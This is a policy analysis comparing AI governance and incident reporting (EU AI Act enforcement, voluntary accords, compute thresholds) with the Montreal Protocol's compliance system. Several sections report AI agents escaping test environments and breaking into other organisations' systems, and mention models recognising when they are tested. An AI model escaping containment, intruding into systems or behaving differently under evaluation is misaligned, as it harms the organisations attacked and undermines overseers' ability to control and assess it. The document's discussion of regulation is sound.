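### Whether a yearly report is too slow

The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks will be roughly three to six times as long by the UN panel's next annual report, which is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*). Ressa said AI "changes faster than any of us can write about" (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)).

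The short briefs partly address this. The UN panel published its account of the July break-in on 21 September, as an unedited advance version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested reports every six months, with extra ones on urgent subjects. More frequent reports help less if the members have to agree on the findings first. Ressa said the July report included only findings with broad scientific consensus, and consensus takes longest to form on the newest evidence.

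Findings about feasibility also go out of date at different speeds. Test scores can be obsolete within months, and so can a finding about how much access testers need, since models are getting better at recognising tests. Chips, data centres and inspection equipment change more slowly, so an assessment of whether inspectors can count chips and meter their use could stay useful for several years. A new way of spreading a training run across many small sites might still overturn it.

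A standing AI panel could also revise its findings during negotiations, as the ozone Panel did in 2016. But it would need to start before governments were ready to agree, because monitoring devices may take years to design and test. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for proof of a danger may get it too late to act. If they also wait until then to ask which controls work, they will have to choose between untested rules and further delay.

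## Reporting and compliance for AI

Under the Montreal Protocol, every government knows the limits it must meet, reports its own data, answers to a committee of other governments and can lose its trade rights. The main arrangements for AI have only some of these features. The EU's AI Act is the only one with legal penalties, and it applies to companies rather than countries.

| Arrangement | Rule | Who reports | Who reviews | What follows a breach |
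|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yearly limits on controlled gases | Countries | Implementation Committee and Meeting of the Parties | Help, a caution or suspended rights |
| EU AI Act | Duties to document, test and secure general-purpose models | Companies | European Commission | Required fixes, fines or removal from the market |
| Council of Europe convention | Duty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Countries | Conference of the Parties | Discussion and negotiation |
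| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Voluntary code of conduct | Companies that choose to | Nobody; the OECD publishes the answers | Bad publicity at most |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises on internal controls | Companies, internally | External auditors and board committees | No legal penalty |

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The EU's working definition covers models that can generate language and took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

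The Act adds duties for companies with the most capable models, which it treats as a "systemic risk". *Article 55*, which RGPD reproduces, requires these companies to test their models for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from hackers and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

Companies supply most of the information, as governments do under the ozone treaty. The European Commission has a standard form for incident reports and says that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Firms that build products on someone else's model can also complain through the Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, and whistleblowers have a separate tool. Under the ozone procedure, only a government or the Secretariat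 can start a case.

The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before it demands information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a formal demand to include a deadline and a warning about fines. The Commission can then test the model, require changes, or have it restricted or withdrawn. The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows the Commission to close the case if the company offers during the dialogue to fix a systemic risk, by making that offer binding. These commitments resemble the action plans that the Implementation Committee agrees with countries.

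The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and it could exceed a small start-up's yearly sales. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

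The company duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026 and relied on voluntary cooperation in the meantime. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access. A company that now refuses to let the Commission test its model risks a fine.

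### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests in late August. In one, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

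In the following weeks the Commission turned to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the Commission sent detailed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes sources who said the Commission first approached the companies in October. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

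Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This is a harder problem than late reporting, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. HFC reporting has the same weakness, but scientists partly make up for it by measuring HFCs in the air. The closest equivalent for AI is reports from victims and journalists, who learn only of incidents that cause visible damage.

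By early December the Commission had only asked the two companies questions. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January, about half a year after the break-in at Hugging Face. That would be quick compared with the ozone treaty, whose parties took six years to suspend North Korea's trade rights after it first exceeded its limits, but an AI model can change several times in half a year.

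### Incidents during testing

The Commission may not have the power to punish the most serious incidents of 2026, because the Act contains exemptions for research and the agents escaped while the companies were testing them. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape a test environment. Lawyers disagree about how far it reaches (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

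Article 55 requires the companies to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which fits that wording. The companies' best argument is that the exemption exists so that they can experiment before release. The Commission's case would be easier to make about a model that was already on sale when the agents escaped.

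A ruling in the companies' favor would leave a large gap, because developers often run a new model internally before releasing it. An ozone-style rule would avoid this by counting everything a factory makes, including what it never sells.

### Voluntary and state-based arrangements

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is binding, unlike most international commitments on AI, which Natorski describes as soft law, but its duties are broad. Governments must ensure that their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they can choose how to apply these principles to private companies. The convention does not cover national security and mostly excludes research.

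The convention's members meet in a Conference of the Parties, and each must report on its measures within two years of joining. The convention was not yet in force in mid-2025, so the first reports can't be due before the second half of 2027. Even then, the Conference will have no figures to compare with a limit. One government might report a new law and another a training course for officials, and both could claim to have complied. The convention provides for negotiation if members disagree, but not for penalties.

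The G7's Hiroshima process has a reporting framework for companies. The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire based on it. Companies describe how they identify risks, secure their models and test them. Around twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had answered by spring 2025. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare what companies claim to do, but it doesn't audit the companies. A company with poor security can also choose not to answer.

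The OECD has also written a common format for describing AI incidents. The European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance that incident reporting for high-risk AI systems would follow it wherever possible. A shared format would let regulators in different countries recognise the same incident, much as the ozone treaty's standard forms let the Secretariat match one country's exports with another's imports.

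Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. An external auditor could still be useful because someone outside the company would see its records, though much would depend on who chooses the auditor and whether it can publish findings the company dislikes.

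After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and regular talks, with the next round due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel sets no limits, so neither government can breach one. It resembles a hotline, which is meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. No use of the channel had become public by early October 2026, but this is weak evidence that it was idle, because the two governments could pass on a warning without announcing it.

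### Binding companies instead of countries

A rule for companies has some advantages over a treaty. The EU didn't need agreement from the US or China to make American and Chinese developers answer its questions. It can also fine companies, whereas the ozone parties can only suspend a country's rights or withhold money. The Commission has shown that it will fine large American companies, imposing penalties totalling €890 million on Google in July 2026 under a different digital law, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

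The EU's leverage comes from its market, so it is weakest over developers with no European customers. It is also weak over governments' own models, because the Act excludes military and national security uses. Because a foreign company's home government never accepted the rules, it can treat a fine as an attack on its industry. Bloomberg reports that the planned cases could worsen relations with the United States, where Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

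A government that ratifies the Montreal Protocol has to control its industry. Its own officials issue the licences, so it can't complain that foreigners are regulating its companies. An AI treaty could work the same way, but no government has yet agreed to take responsibility for all the models its companies train.

The EU is renewing its push for a global AI pact after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the November elections, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter is published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. Virkkunen is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Several campaign groups have also urged EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

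### Computing power as a unit

Ozone officials can add up a country's HFCs because the parties assigned every gas a warming value. AI has no agreed equivalent. Counting incidents would be a poor substitute. Recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, according to the World Internet Conference, but in that total a fake video counts the same as an agent that breaks into a company. Test scores are closer to what regulators care about, but developers can train for the test and some models can detect when they are being tested.

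The best candidate so far for a quantity that AI developers could report is the number of operations a computer performs to train a model. Developers have to plan this number in advance to rent or buy enough chips, so a regulator could ask for it before training starts. The chips are physical goods with few suppliers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Some of them treat chips as a control point, the way nuclear agreements treat the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb.

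EU law already uses this unit. *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is among the most capable. At half speed, the 20,000-chip data centre in the earlier example would pass the lower EU threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations in under three hours and the higher one in less than twelve days.

But crossing the threshold only triggers more duties, and a company can cross it as often as it likes if it does the required testing. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company can also argue that its model is less capable than its computing power would suggest. The Commission, in turn, can add a model that is below the threshold. The drafters evidently didn't want to rely on computing power alone.

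The meaning of the 10<sup>25</sup>-operation threshold changes over time. A tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate as much in 2040 as in 2020, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in three years and no longer exceed the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies exceed it with fairly ordinary models, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission can change the number without a new law, much as the ozone parties can adjust warming values, but it would have to do so far more often.

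Running a trained model can also be dangerous. Someone can use a tonne of gas only once, but can copy a trained model any number of times without more training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage while running. A limit on training would not have restricted how many of them ran at once, so a treaty might need a second limit on the computing power used to run models.

National totals could also miss some training runs. For example, a company in country A can train a model on chips rented in country B. If A counts only training on its own territory, and B counts only training by its own companies, neither counts the run. Counting by location makes inspection easier, but it could penalise countries that host data centres for foreign customers.

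Limits on computing power would also favour the countries that already have the most of it. Hatz describes how the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology in the 1940s. One of the reviewed studies attributes the rejection to fear that the plan would lock in American dominance. The ozone treaty dealt with a similar objection by giving developing countries later deadlines and money. An AI treaty might need to do the same for countries with few chips.

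According to Uuk, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed an open letter to EU leaders complaining that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories ask the EU to build the capacity to check what companies say about computing use and test results, though the monitoring devices this may require are mostly unproven.

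### Helping or punishing

The EU also starts with cooperation. The European Commission calls its technical talks with companies a "first tool of choice" and reserves its other powers for when the talks are not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, described the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office followed the same order in August, when it sent one set of requests to companies that had stayed away from the talks.

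Giving a party several years to comply, as countries get with their ozone plans, makes sense for missing documents, because a training summary that arrives six months late does little permanent harm. The damage is also small when a country exceeds its HCFC limit by a few tonnes, and it can return to its limit the next year. But an AI developer given several years to improve its security could have its weights stolen in the first month, and it couldn't get them back.

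Regulators mostly learn about problems from the people responsible for them, who will report more if reporting brings help than if it brings only punishment. Countries reported their own difficulties in meeting the limits in the early years of the Montreal Protocol, which supports this point for governments. A government that discovers a secret training run on its territory might likewise tell other countries if it expected help investigating, but keep quiet if it expected sanctions.

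Suppose, as an invented example, that AI companies have 100 serious near misses a year. Under a strict regime they report 20 and the regulator makes sure they fix all of them, which leaves 80 unfixed. Under a helping regime they report 70 and fix nine out of ten, which leaves 37. Companies that fear no penalty might take less care, but if near misses rose to 150 a year, the helping regime would still leave about 56 unfixed. The strict regime would leave fewer unfixed only if leniency raised near misses above 216 a year. Nobody knows the real rates, and near misses differ greatly in how much harm they could have done.

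The ozone evidence also comes from countries that needed money. A large AI company can pay for its own security, so help would have to take another form, such as intelligence agencies' warnings about hackers, expert testing or a lower fine. The AI Act already allows for lower fines, since the Commission must take a company's commitments into account when it sets one. The ozone model fits poorer countries better, because their regulators may lack the staff to investigate an incident.

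A regulator can help a company that reports a danger and still stop the danger at once. It could order the company to shut down a leaking system on the day it reports the leak, and still promise not to fine it for reporting. The ozone procedure never needed an emergency stop, because its response can wait for the next yearly meeting. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model, but it has to learn of the danger first. A company that expects to lose its product if it reports has a reason to delay.
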